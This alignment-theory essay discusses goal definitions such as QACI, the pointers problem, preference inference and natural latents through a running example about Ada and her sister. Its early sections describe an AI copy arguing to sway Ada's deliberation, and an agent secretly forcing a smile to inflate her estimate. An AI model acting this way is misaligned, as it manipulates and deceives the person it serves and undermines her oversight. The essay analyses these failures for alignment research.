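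QACI removes some of these opportunities. Ada's counterfactual week can take place before the agent's launch, so the agent can't send her messages. She also scores individual actions, and if she bases each score on the action's consequences, the agent's readiness to refuse doesn't change any of the scores. But the consequences of an action such as "build a successor" depend on how the successor would behave, so to score it she has to predict another agent that may be trying to influence her prediction.

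Demski describes a more extreme case, in which an AI has coherent extrapolated volition as its goal and discovers an exact copy of itself inside the extrapolation. Suppose that the hypothetical Ada consults this copy during her week. Left alone, she would decide to keep the orchard, and the agent has a 0.7 chance of managing that, because of her debts. A sale would be certain to succeed. If the copy argues for selling, it has a 0.8 chance of persuading her. The copy and the agent make the same decisions, so the agent compares

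stay neutral: 0.7

argue for selling: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.94

The agent argues for selling and then carries out Ada's wishes. Everything in the goal still refers to what the designer intended, including Ada and her deliberation. The agent faithfully follows the conclusion of that deliberation, but its own argument helped shape it.

Demski compares this to time travel. An agent that serves only Ada's values as they are now has no reason to change her, because any change would come too late to count. It would have a reason if it could travel back and change her earlier, and a copy inside the deliberation gives it much the same power. Designers could try to keep copies out of the deliberation, or allow them in but prevent them from manipulating anyone. Demski doubts that there is a perfect solution.

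The best idea Demski has seen, which probably comes from Stuart Armstrong, is to remove the manipulative causal pathways from the agent's model before it makes a decision. The agent would then plan as if its arguments had no effect on Ada. Someone has to decide which pathways are manipulative, and the edited model can make strange predictions. In Demski's example, an AI must not manipulate its creator Sally, who is in a room with Ben. Both hear the same words and would react the same way, but the AI plans as if it could influence only Ben. If people would adopt any values the AI suggested, then after the pathway is cut, the AI would serve a mixture of all those values, weighted by how likely it originally thought it was to suggest each one.

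### The state of both proposals

No AI system in use in 2026 appears to have a goal of either kind, and neither definition is complete enough for anyone to build a system that does. Christiano has since worked with a different definition of the utility function. He said it wasn't clear whether an AI capable of acquiring power could reason about the abstract number in his 2012 version. He was also concerned, though less so, that the number depends on the decisions of hypothetical humans very unlike real ones.

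Leake and Persson published this mathematical version of QACI in 2023 and believed they had filled in most of the critical details. The remaining placeholders seem important, however, because the protection against forged replies depends on the choice of hash function and on how the definition measures simplicity. Leake also considered a simpler version without the random file, in which the user would be whatever is interacting with the computer that runs the agent. That version would need much less mathematics, but in the orchard example it would usually identify the niece as the user, because she is usually the one at the computer.

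## Serving values that depend on a person's own picture of the world

Suppose the agent has correctly identified Ada, not her niece, as the person it serves, and knows that she wants her sister to be happy. The sister lives abroad, and Ada sees her only in photographs. The sister's happiness is a variable in Ada's picture of the world. The agent has a different picture, so it has to work out what in its own model, if anything, corresponds to this variable.

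*The Pointers Problem* sets out this difficulty for an idealised person who reasons perfectly, so none of the trouble comes from human irrationality.

### A perfect reasoner with a small model

Wentworth's person has a causal model, which is a network of variables *X* with arrows running from causes to effects. She chooses the action that maximises

E[*u*(*X*) | do(action)]

The "do" means she sets a variable from outside instead of observing its value. Most of the variables are latent, and her utility *u* depends mainly on the latent ones.

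A person's head is much smaller than the world, so she can't store a value for every variable. Wentworth compares her model of the world to a program that could generate an infinite list but computes only the entries somebody asks for. Programmers call this *lazy evaluation*. She evaluates her utility the same way. If *u* is a sum with one term for each person, *f*(X₁) + *f*(X₂) + …, and her decision affects only the third person, she can compare her options by looking at *f*(X₃) alone. She can therefore care about the happiness of people she has never thought about without estimating it.

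She may also never learn how well things went. Wentworth imagines paying to have your name etched on a plaque that leaves the solar system on a spacecraft. If someone removes the plaque just before the launch, you have lost what you paid for, and you may never find out. An agent can't learn values like this by waiting for the person to judge the outcome.

The pointers problem is to determine which variables in the world, or in another model, correspond to a person's latent variables, and what "correspond" should mean. The correspondence can be missing or hard to find for several reasons. The agent's model may contain nothing similar to her variable. She may never have estimated the variable, so she has no opinion of it to consult. Her data may not determine its value. Her model may also predict badly.

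If the agent plans with Ada's model, it makes her mistakes, but a better model may not contain the variables she values. For example, a person may value the happiness of ghosts, which a more accurate model would leave out. Designers can improve the agent's model, but they can't choose Ada's model to match it.

Wentworth thinks some variables are easier to match across models than the ghosts are. An alien with a very different model could still notice trees, because examining one tree helps to predict the next. ("Checking which concepts two world models must share" covers when such agreement is guaranteed.) For now, suppose that the agent's model does contain the sister's happiness. It still matters whether the agent serves that variable or Ada's estimate of it.

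### Forcing a smile

Let H be the event that the sister is happy. Ada gives it a probability of 0.5. Then a photograph arrives, and she believes it will show a smile with probability 0.9 if her sister is happy and 0.3 if she isn't. Bayes' rule gives her new estimate:

P(H | smile) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.75

P(H | no smile) = (0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.125

The agent can force the sister to smile for the camera, which doesn't make her happier, or it can arrange real help, which raises the probability that she is happy to 0.7. Ada won't know about either action. With real help, the photograph shows a smile with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72, so Ada's estimate will average 0.72 × 0.75 + 0.28 × 0.125 = 0.575.

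| What the agent does | Ada's estimate, on average | True probability that her sister is happy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Arranges real help | 0.575 | 0.7 |
| Forces a smile | 0.75 | 0.5 |

An agent that maximises Ada's estimate forces the smile. It could also help, but her estimate would still be 0.75, so the agent has no reason to help.

More reliable photographs would make the problem worse. Suppose a photograph shows the sister smiling with probability 0.99 if she is happy and 0.01 if she isn't. Real help now raises Ada's average estimate to 0.692, but a forced smile raises it to 0.99. The gap grows from 0.175 to 0.298 because Ada has more reason to believe what she sees.

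Suspicion doesn't change the ranking either. If Ada thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that somebody is staging the smiles, a smile raises her estimate only to about 0.59. But no photograph raises it higher, so forcing the smile is still the best way to raise it.

Telling Ada what the agent did would change her ranking. If she knows that the agent forced the smile, the photograph gives her no information and her estimate stays at 0.5. If she knows about the help, she expects 0.7. So the agent could ask her to rank its possible actions instead of the resulting pictures.

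According to *The Pointers Problem*, this works only if the person can compute an action's effects, has a model accurate enough to get them right, and can represent the action in that model. Ada meets the last condition because she knows what a forced smile is. In Wentworth's example, a thinker from before modern science might have no way to represent genetic engineering.

### One illness or five linked symptoms

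Demski's essay on variations of the pointers problem describes a case in which the agent's model has no variable for the thing a person cares about. People talk about depression as if it were a single hidden condition that causes various symptoms. According to Demski, many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce each other. Suppose they are right and people can't track all the links between the problems. An AI that can track them may have no variable for depression, even though people want it to get rid of depression.

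Suppose Ada's sister has insomnia, fatigue, poor appetite, low mood and poor concentration. In Ada's model, one variable D causes all five. Her prior for D is 0.5, and she thinks each symptom has a probability of 0.8 with D and 0.2 without it, independently of the others. Each symptom present multiplies the odds of D by 4, and each one missing divides them by 4. With all five present, the odds are 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1, so she is 99.9 per cent sure of D.

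The agent's model includes the five symptoms and the links between them, but not D. It arranges separate treatments for the insomnia, the fatigue and the poor appetite, and all three symptoms go away. Low mood and poor concentration remain, but the agent expects them to fade over the next few months because the problems sustaining them have gone.

How much depression is left? Here are some ways to answer in Ada's terms:

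- *Count the symptoms.* Two of the five remain, so the answer is 0.4.
- *Apply Ada's formula to the symptoms she would see today.* The odds are 4² ÷ 4³, or 1 to 4, so the probability of D is 0.2.
- *Follow the arrows in her model.* The treatments acted on symptoms, and in her model symptoms don't affect D. Its probability is still 0.999.

Following the arrows in Ada's model gave the right answer for the photograph, because an effect you have produced yourself isn't evidence of its usual cause. But Ada was right about the causes of smiles and is wrong about the causes of insomnia. An agent that always follows her arrows will conclude that the treatments achieved nothing, while one that ignores the arrows has no reason not to force smiles. To tell the two cases apart, an agent has to know something about the world that isn't in her model.

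Demski warns that the agent shouldn't adopt the goal of convincing people it has cured depression, which repeats the forced smile problem. Demski also warns against falling back on the flawed human model, because then the agent's help will be poor.

An AI fluent in English probably contains something that corresponds to Ada's concept of "depression", since it can discuss the subject with her at length. But the designer still has to find which part of the model that is and attach the goal to it.

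### Translating her variables

Wentworth's approach, as Demski describes it, treats the two ontologies as languages and looks for the most faithful translation between them. The agent then serves the translated values. This is attractive because the agent can keep its better model without changing Ada's values.

In the depression case, the answer depends on what "faithful" means. The three answers above are all translations of a sort, but they disagree about whether the sister is nearly well or as ill as before. De Blanc's criterion would favour a translation that preserves predictions. But Ada's model makes false predictions about what happens when somebody treats insomnia, and such a translation would preserve those too.

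There may also be no good translation. In that case, Demski wants an agent to fail gracefully instead of using the least bad one. Designers could build a translator that reports an error when nothing matches well, although de Blanc's method can't do this.

Demski also objects that it isn't clear why Ada should want a translation. Suppose the agent firmly believes that the moon is made of blue cheese. It could translate all of her values perfectly and still make plans that rely on the cheese. These plans are bad from her point of view, however good the translation is. So she has reason to want an agent that starts from her *prior* (her beliefs before the evidence comes in) as well as her utility function. She loses nothing by this if she trusts the way the agent learns, because an agent that started from her prior would come to trust that way of learning too.

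Many people find the proposal alarming because human beliefs contain a lot of nonsense, and they don't want a powerful AI to act on it. Demski answers that the prior should be the one people would endorse on reflection, not the one a scientist could extract from their behaviour or brains. This makes the proposal more attractive, but it also makes it depend on a deliberation, which is hard to define.

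### Models that Ada would trust

Demski suggests that an AI should try to maximise people's values using models that, *according to human beliefs*, track the things people care about. Ada needs to believe that when the agent's estimate of her sister's condition goes up, the condition itself has probably improved, but she doesn't need to understand the five linked symptoms.

The relevant correlation is between the agent's estimate and the true value, as Ada sees it. If the agent instead tried to make its estimate agree with Ada's, it could do so by fooling her.

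Demski describes a psychiatrist with a medical degree, a good grasp of philosophy, a doctorate in psychology and a Nobel prize for a theory of depression that has led to better treatments. Most people would trust this psychiatrist's judgement of how depressed somebody is over their own, even if the theory describes depression in terms they have never heard of.

Suppose Ada thinks the agent would be right 95 per cent of the time about whether her sister is happy. A smile in a photograph raises Ada's credence that her sister is happy from 0.5 to 0.75, but a positive report from the agent would raise it to 0.95. She therefore prefers the agent to act on its own assessment. Forcing her sister to smile wouldn't raise that assessment, because the agent would know what caused the smile, but arranging real help would.

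This handles the depression case better than translation does. Nobody has to decide in advance whether the right number is 0.4, 0.2 or 0.999. If Ada would trust the agent's model of the symptoms, the agent uses it. If she wouldn't trust any available model, the agent isn't permitted to act on one, and the failure is at least visible.

But it relies on Ada's beliefs about what deserves trust, which an agent can also influence. A fraud with a forged Nobel prize would meet the same standard as the real psychiatrist. The agent would gain from making Ada trust a model that is easy to satisfy, unless the designer fixes the date of the beliefs that count. But if the designer uses her beliefs from before anyone explained the links between the symptoms, the agent may have to ignore a model that she would now accept.

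Ada could also trust the wrong expert without any interference. Demski accepts that the standard is subjective. A hidden variable such as depression may not exist objectively, so people must decide what counts as a more accurate model of it. That seems reasonable for depression, which is partly a question of where to draw a boundary. It is harder to accept when Ada trusts an astrologer about her sister's health, because she is just mistaken. Demski would again appeal to the standards Ada would endorse on reflection.

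Demski also mentions that the agent could avoid the question by following a policy that people expect to have good results, without anyone checking that it tracks each variable they care about. For example, Ada can expect that treating her sister's insomnia will be good for her sister without deciding whether "depression" is the right word for what improved.

### Treating Ada as a learner

In a formal review below Wentworth's essay, the reviewer objects that the essay gives the person a fixed model of the world, while real people learn. Ada already has some idea of how she would change her mind about depression, so the agent shouldn't treat her current model as final. The reviewer is almost certainly Vanessa Kosoy, since they call Kosoy's 2019 article *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* "my article".

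The review starts from a coarse *ontological model*, which contains only the distinctions that matter to Ada's values. The model has a set of states S₀, a reward *r* for each state, and a loose description of what each action leads to. This description gives a *set* of probability distributions for each state and action instead of a single one.

Every hypothesis that Ada might come to believe is then a refinement of the coarse model. It has its own, more detailed states S, and a map ι that assigns each of them to a coarse state. The detailed predictions have to be consistent with the coarse ones. The reward of a detailed state *s* is the reward of its coarse state:

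*r*(ι(*s*))

Suppose Ada's coarse model has two states for her sister, "happy", worth 1, and "unhappy", worth 0. In this model, real help leads to "happy" with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. A more detailed hypothesis might divide "happy" into content and elated, and "unhappy" into sad and numb. If it predicts that help leads to these four states with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the total probability of "happy" is 0.7. This is within the coarse model's range, so Ada can consider the hypothesis, and it gives the help a value of 0.7. A hypothesis that gave "happy" a probability of 0.95 would contradict her coarse model.

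The result resembles de Blanc's U∘φ, but de Blanc looks for φ after the agent has changed its model. Here the map is part of each hypothesis from the start, so no change of model within the prior can leave the goal undefined.

The sets of distributions come from *infra-Bayesianism*, Kosoy's theory for learners whose hypotheses can't capture the whole world. Kosoy explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that almost all theoretical work on reinforcement learning assumes that one of the learner's hypotheses is true, but the real world is more complex than any of them. In a later episode, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy said that such an agent assumes an adversary picks the worst distribution in the set, and chooses the action that does best on this assumption. An agent that knew only the coarse model would value real help at 0.6, the bottom of the range, which is still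 higher than the 0.5 it gets from forcing a smile.

The coarse model never changes, so it has to be vague wherever a more definite claim would rule out the truth. If Ada's coarse model includes the claim that treating symptoms has no effect on depression, a hypothesis that treatment does have an effect isn't a refinement of that model. The agent then can't adopt the truth about her sister, whatever the evidence. Making the coarse model vaguer would allow the agent to adopt it, but someone has to know which parts to make vaguer.

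Somebody also has to supply the maps. Five symptoms that are each present or absent can occur in 2⁵ = 32 combinations. A map labels each combination "depressed" or "not depressed", so there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible maps. Requiring consistency with the coarse model rules out some of them, but two maps can be compatible with exactly the same predictions about what anybody will observe, and then no evidence can distinguish them. The agent will use whichever map is more probable under Ada's prior, if her prior ranks them at all.

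Kosoy's review acknowledges that it is unclear what guarantees a learner can have when observation can't distinguish between hypotheses. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* makes the related point that when rewards depend on unobserved states, a learner can't learn to do well without certain assumptions about the reward function.

The review then turns to how the agent acquires Ada's goal. Following Demski, it has the agent adopt her prior as well as her utility function, so that she has reason to approve of running the agent. But to infer both from her behavior, the agent has to assume that she already acts almost as well as her prior allows. It is then puzzling how an agent with the same prior and utility function could do any better.

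Kosoy's answer is that the agent has different inputs and outputs from Ada's. It might be able to read the sister's medical tests, and it has a programmable computer, which the theory treats as one more device that the agent can operate and observe. The computer lets the agent work with hypotheses too complicated for Ada, so the theory can represent greater intelligence as better equipment. This solves the puzzle, but it doesn't explain how anyone would measure Ada's prior, since most people have never considered how likely it is that their sister's happiness depends on one brain chemical or another.

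### Working out what brain states refer to

A designer who can't get the necessary information from Ada's behaviour might examine her brain. June Ku's *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (2019) is about how an AI with unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world, including the brains in it, could derive people's values. *Metasemantics* is the study of how words and mental states come to mean what they do.

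In the first stage, the AI finds the form of Ada's thoughts by looking for a *decision algorithm*, with beliefs and preferences as its parts, that her brain could be running. Ku's outline, *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, requires a map from brain states to states of the algorithm. Letting the brain run for a moment and then applying the map must give the same result as applying the map first and then running the algorithm.

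Many algorithms may pass this test. The AI prefers those that compress a description of the brain's behaviour, explain a lot of it, have coherent probabilities, and choose sensible means to their ends. The last two criteria are a version of what philosophers call *charity*, which means interpreting people as reasonable where possible.

In the second stage, the AI works out what the thoughts are about. The simplest mental states refer only to sensations, and the AI builds other meanings from these using logic and causal relations. Ku holds that "external reference is earned". Ada is thinking about *the cause of* certain sensations if her brain works as though it were reasoning about that cause, and if this explains her behaviour better than supposing she reasons about the sensations alone.

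This gives the right result for the photograph. Ada's thoughts about her sister go beyond the pattern of light in a picture. She asks why her sister is smiling, and she would feel cheated if she learned that somebody had forced her sister to smile. The best explanation of her reasoning is that she cares about whatever normally causes a smile.

The same method has trouble with depression. If Ada's concept means "the common cause of these five symptoms", and the symptoms cause each other, then nothing fits the concept. The AI identifies her concept correctly and finds that she is worried about something that doesn't exist, while her sister still can't sleep. Ku could reply that Ada's full concept is richer than this, since she would probably say that she wants the symptoms themselves to go if they have no common cause. But then what the AI should aim for depends on how Ada is disposed to revise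 her concept, much as it does for Demski and Kosoy.

A critic in the comments on Ku's *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI* doubts that meaning can be found in the brain alone. Inside a simple thermostat, a metal strip bends and closes a switch. You can't tell whether the thermostat is trying to warm or cool the room until you know whether the switch controls a heater or an air conditioner. Similarly, a new superintelligence that first met a person with electrodes in their pleasure centres might conclude that people value pleasant brain states. It might reach a different conclusion if it first met people in their ancestral environment, even though their brains would be nearly the same.

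Ku replies that meaning includes more than reference. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" may pick out the same animals, but they mean different things because their *intensions* differ. An intension is roughly a function that gives a term's referent in each possible world. Ku's view, a modern form of descriptivism, is that the brain determines the intension and the world then determines the referent.

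The critic's stronger point is about what makes an explanation "better". A being that could predict every particle in Ada's brain would gain nothing by describing her in terms of beliefs and wants, so it would need to be told to interpret her by human standards for a good interpretation. Ku's criteria of compression and charity are an attempt to write those standards down, but whether they are the right ones is an open question.

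The proposal also assumes part of what the pointers problem asks for. In a reply below the outline, Ku says that the initial version takes the ontology of the world as given, perhaps by an oracle or by the model the AI has inferred. Ku's account of how Ada's concepts could refer to things in a world model therefore depends on already having a suitable model. If the AI's model describes the sister only as a huge number of particles, the method still has to find a happy sister among them.

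Ku wrote the theory as a program, which makes it unusually precise for work on this subject. Ku reports that about 42 per cent of the program's procedures, generally the easier ones, had an automated test. The full program could not run on any real computer. One reader compared it to AIXI, which is also useless in practice but may be useful as an ideal.

### Why Ada's choices can't settle what she values

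Kosoy's review has the agent infer Ada's utility function and prior from her behaviour. Even if Ada is perfectly rational, this leaves a lot open. Her choices depend on her estimates of latent variables, never on the variables themselves. We can therefore replace her utility function with one that mentions only what she observes, *o*, and what she does, *d*:

*u*′(*o*, *d*) = E[*u*(*X*) | *o*, do(*d*)]

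If Ada had the utility function *u*′ instead, she would make exactly the same choices. She would still refuse to stage a photograph herself, because *u*′ depends on her own actions and assigns only 0.5 to a smile she has staged. But if the *agent* secretly stages the photograph, *u*′ assigns it 0.75, the value of an ordinary smile. Ada's choices therefore fit both functions equally well, but only the original gives the agent a reason to leave the photograph alone.

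People aren't perfectly rational, and this adds a different kind of ambiguity. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) describe a person as a *reward function* R, which represents what she wants, and a *planner* p, which turns wants into behaviour and includes all her biases. A pair (p, R) fits her behaviour, a policy π, if p(R) = π.

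Every reward function fits, given a suitable planner. Suppose Ada pays for her sister's treatment. She may want her sister to be well and be good at getting what she wants. She may also want her sister to suffer and be so irrational that she always does the opposite of what would achieve it. In symbols, if −p is the planner defined by −p(R) = p(−R), then

−p(−R) = p(R) = π

No observation of Ada can distinguish (p, R) from (−p, −R), because they predict the same behaviour in every situation.

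The usual remedy for this kind of ambiguity is to prefer simple explanations. Mindermann and Armstrong show that this fails when simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest program that produces a pair. Two minus signs turn one pair into the other. If they add at most three bits to a program, a prior that halves the weight for each extra bit gives one pair at most eight times the weight of the other. Either pair could get the larger weight, and no amount of data would change the ratio.

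Other explanations are simpler still, and equally useless:

- Ada wants nothing, and her planner produces π whatever she wants.
- She wants to do exactly what she does, and she is perfectly rational about it.
- She wants not to do what she does, and she is perfectly irrational about it.

Each of these is only slightly longer than a description of π, so they are all close to the shortest possible explanation of her behaviour. A sensible account of Ada is probably much longer, because it has to specify which of her choices are mistakes and how large each one is. Mindermann and Armstrong point out that irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a full account would have to include facts like that. If these details add 1,000 bits, the simplicity prior favours the useless explanations by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

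The claim that a sensible account is so much longer is a conjecture, supported by an informal argument. The rest is proved for any programming language in which operations such as the double minus sign are short. Someone could invent a language in which the true account of Ada has the code "0", but they would have to know that account already.

This is a separate obstacle from the pointers problem. Mindermann and Armstrong assume that the observer knows the person's behaviour perfectly and knows her environment. Even if Ada and the observer share an ontology, with one variable for the sister's happiness that means the same to both, the sign of Ada's preference is still undetermined. The pointers problem can arise without this ambiguity. An agent given Ada's true utility function, "minimise D", would still have to find out what D is in a model that contains only five linked symptoms.

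People often agree in their judgments of what someone else wants. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what mistakes they are likely to make, and that people didn't learn these assumptions from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions* and think an AI will need some of them too.

Ku's principle of charity is an assumption of this kind. It counts against the account on which Ada hates her sister and always fails to harm her, since that makes Ada as irrational as possible. But it doesn't count against the account on which she only wants to do exactly what she does, because on that account she never makes a mistake. To exclude that account, Ku has to rely on the requirement that the algorithm match the causal processes in Ada's brain, and an AI can't check that match by watching what she does.

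## Checking which concepts two world models must share

Ada would be much better off if she knew, before anyone examined the agent's model, that it contained something corresponding to her sister's happiness. The most developed attempt to guarantee this is the theory of *natural latents*, by Wentworth and David Lorell. Their 2025 paper *Natural Latents* examines when one reasoner can be certain that a latent variable in its model is a function of the latent variables in another reasoner's model, whatever those are.

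The idea behind the theory is the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, the conjecture that very different minds in the same world will end up with many of the same concepts. Wentworth and Lorell note that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have picked out most of the possible referents before hearing it. They also cite signs that neural networks tend to develop similar representations. But those networks learn from photographs and text produced by humans, so some of the agreement may come from the shared source, and it can't guarantee that two world models share a concept.

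### Mediation and redundancy

Take two parts of the world that Ada and the agent can both observe, X₁ and X₂, such as her sister's letters and her sister's medical records. A latent variable Λ *mediates* between them if it accounts for everything they have in common. Someone who knows Λ then learns nothing more about the records by reading the letters:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

A latent variable R is *redundant* if either part alone is enough to work it out:

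R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A natural latent can be estimated from any one of several parts of a system, and it accounts for everything those parts have in common. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. You can estimate the temperature from any reasonably large chunk of the gas, and chunks that are far apart have nothing else in common.

Now suppose that Ada's model and the agent's give the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂. The main theorem is that if R is redundant in Ada's model and Λ mediates in the agent's, then R is a function of Λ. The paper proves it with diagrams that also keep track of errors, but there is a short argument for the exact case:

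1. In Ada's model, f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal. They depend only on X₁ and X₂, where the models agree, so they are always equal in the agent's model too.
2. Fix Λ at some value. X₁ and X₂ are now independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent as well.
3. Suppose R could still be "happy" with probability *p* and "unhappy" with probability 1 − *p*. Two independent quantities with these probabilities disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). They never disagree, so *p* is 0 or 1.

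Λ can be all of the agent's latent variables, so Ada doesn't need to know which of them matter. She can check redundancy in her own model without inspecting the agent's. She can't tell from outside whether the agent's latents mediate, but a model that left a lot of agreement unexplained would be rather poor.

Redundancy is also necessary if Ada wants a guarantee that covers every possible agent. An agent could use the letters, X₁, as its latent variable. This mediates trivially, because once you know X₁ it can't vary with anything. Any concept Ada can recover from this agent has to be a function of the letters alone. By the same argument, a concept she can recover from an agent that uses the records has to be a function of the records alone. Wentworth and Lorell also require Ada's latent to mediate, which excludes useless cases such as a constant. If the agent's latent is natural as well,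 the two latents determine each other.

The agent that uses the letters as its concept satisfies the theorem, but the result is disappointing. The sister's happiness is a function of that concept only because the concept is a complete copy of her correspondence, and somebody would still have to write the function that computes her happiness from it.

### Three bits and two cameras

Suppose two cameras watch Ada's orchard. The north camera records whether the trees are in leaf (B) and whether there is a blackbird on the north fence (N₁). The south camera also records B, along with whether there is a blackbird on the south fence (N₂). The three facts are independent of one another, and each is as likely as not:

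X₁ = (B, N₁)  X₂ = (B, N₂)

| Latent variable | Does it mediate? | Can either camera recover it? |
|---|---|---|
| B | Yes, because only the two birds are left, and they are independent | Yes |
| (B, N₁) | Yes, because it fixes everything on the north camera | No, the south camera doesn't show the north fence |
| N₁ | No, because both cameras still show B | No |
| A constant | No | Yes, trivially |

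So B is the natural latent. If Ada's model uses B and the agent's uses the pair (B, N₁), the pair mediates, so it determines B. Dropping N₁ translates the agent's latent into Ada's.

It doesn't work the other way round. Suppose Ada cares only about whether the blackbird is on the north fence, with utility 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't, and the agent's latent is just B. The two models predict the cameras equally well. But the blackbird is there half the time whether or not the trees are in leaf, so each value of B gets an expected utility of 0.5 and the agent has no preference between them. The agent could keep N₁, since the north camera recorded it, but it doesn't need N₁ to explain why the two cameras agree.

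A third source of evidence would change this. Suppose a neighbour who can't see the trees hears the blackbird and notes it in a diary, next to the result of her own coin toss. N₁ is natural between the north camera and the diary, because either one reveals it and they have nothing else in common. An agent whose latents explain why the camera and the diary agree has to represent the bird. Whether the agent's model must include what Ada cares about therefore depends on how many separate sources record it, and on whether the agent has to explain why they agree.

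### What the approximate version loses

Exact redundancy almost never occurs in practice. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share*, a post from June 2026, takes two copies of a bit and replaces one of them with a random bit one per cent of the time. The copies still share 0.955 bits of information on average. But apart from constants, nothing computed from one copy is certain to match something computed from the other, so no informative variable is exactly redundant.

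Wentworth and Lorell therefore allow for errors, which they measure in bits. The redundancy error ε_red is the uncertainty (entropy) about R that remains after looking at one part, and the mediation error ε_med is a Kullback–Leibler divergence that measures how far Λ falls short of mediating. The theorem becomes

H(R | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

where H(R | Λ) is the uncertainty about R that remains once Λ is known.

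One worked example is a coin with an unknown bias. Someone tosses it in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails came up more often in each. The majority is usually the same in both batches, and the redundancy error is only 0.058 bits. The bias mediates exactly between the batches, so it determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

That is only an average over all the coins one might meet. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from coins with a bias close to one half, for which the majority is almost a full bit uncertain, and an agent that can choose the coin can choose one of those. Ada has the same problem because the errors in her concepts are averaged over situations that occur now, while the agent's job is to bring about different ones.

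Some error is unavoidable. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (July 2026) measures redundancy a little differently, by how much one view adds about Λ for someone who already has the other view. With I for mutual information, it derives a rule that holds for any latent and any pair of views:

I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) + I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) = [I(Λ; X₁, X₂) − I(X₁; X₂)] + I(X₁; X₂ | Λ)

The bracket is what the concept contains beyond what the views share, and the last term is the agreement between the views that the concept does not explain. For the pair (B, N₁), the right-hand side is (2 − 1) + 0 = 1 bit, which is the information about the blackbird. For two normally distributed measurements with correlation ρ, the left-hand side is at least log₂(1 + ρ) for any latent that mediates perfectly. This bound approaches half a bit per view as the measurements become more alike, and drops to zero only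 when they are identical.

Half a bit may matter less than it sounds. The post finds the same half bit when two people each roll a biased die many times, because pooling their rolls halves the variance of the estimate, however many times they roll. After a million rolls each, half a bit corresponds to uncertainty in roughly the fourth decimal place of the bias. Ada would want to know how much the remaining disagreement affects what she cares about, and the number of bits doesn't measure that.

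Many inferred quantities, or latents, are natural only in a weaker, *stochastic* sense. Each part gives nearly all the information about the latent that the parts give together, but even together they may leave it uncertain. Wentworth and Lorell published a proof that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a nearly-as-good one of the stricter, *deterministic* kind also exists. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Alfred and Jeremy report finding a fatal flaw in the proof after working through it for about 20 hours.

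Lorell has since obtained a new proof with the help of language models, and the proof-checking program Lean accepts it. According to *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic*, the total error grows by a factor of at most 1,771, and commenters have lowered that bound to 96. Lorell's tests suggest that the true factor is about 2. If a stochastic latent has a total error of 0.01 bits, a factor of 2 gives 0.02 bits, but a factor of 96 gives 0.96 bits, which is nearly as much information as the answer to a yes-or-no question can carry.

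### This person, her happiness, and her conclusion

The concept *this person* does well on this check. Ada's face, voice, gait and signature all identify her, and so do other people's memories. A day of good footage is enough to tell who she is, so an agent whose latents explain why Monday's footage resembles Friday's must be able to distinguish her from other people. Her identity doesn't mediate between the two days, because they also share her cold and her new coat. The agent's latents still have to determine her identity because it is redundant, meaning that either day's footage is enough to recover it.

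The approximate theorem is weak on unusual cases, though. Suppose that "Ada's living body is here" and "Ada's conscious mind is here" have the same answer in 999 records out of 1,000, and differ in one because she is in a coma. Knowing one answer leaves at most 0.011 bits of uncertainty about the other. That makes them practically the same concept under the theorem, which can't separate them any better than the album of labelled photographs could.

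*Her happiness* does worse, because each trace of it is weak evidence. The photographs of Ada's sister from the previous section show a smile with probability 0.9 if she is happy and 0.3 if she isn't. A single photograph reduces the uncertainty about her happiness from 1 bit to 0.70 bits. Even if the agent's latents mediate perfectly, the bound is 2 × 0.70 = 1.4 bits, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the original 1 bit.

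Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping many observations into a few large chunks. With two albums of ten photographs each, the redundancy error falls to about 0.05 bits and the bound to about 0.10. But this calculation treats the photographs as independent given her happiness. If the sister always smiles for cameras, both albums reveal that habit, and the variable they share is partly the habit. Pairing an album with a record of how she sleeps would be better, because a camera smile doesn't show up in the sleep record.

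The guarantee also covers only what Ada *takes* the traces to show, because R is a function of the observables and that function comes from her model. If she believes that neat handwriting reveals contentment, an agent that can reconstruct her variable has reconstructed a fact about handwriting. One commenter on *Natural Latents* notes that people often care about things that typical sensor readings don't even approximately determine, and a coauthor agrees.

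*What she would conclude on reflection* may leave no trace if she never reflects. The available evidence then consists of causes of the conclusion, such as her diaries and past decisions. If each of these settled the conclusion on its own, it would be redundant in the way her identity is. But her decision may depend on how she spends the week of reflection. If everything on record leaves a 60 per cent chance that she would keep the orchard, about 0.97 bits of uncertainty remain, out of a maximum of one. Two models can also agree on every observation anyone will ever make and still differ on what she would have concluded after a week of reflection that never happened.

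A designer could avoid this problem by having Ada actually deliberate for the week. If she then tells her lawyer what she has decided and writes it in her diary, her conclusion leaves redundant traces like any other event. This only works for deliberations short enough to carry out, and a forger who can plant both traces can fake her conclusion.

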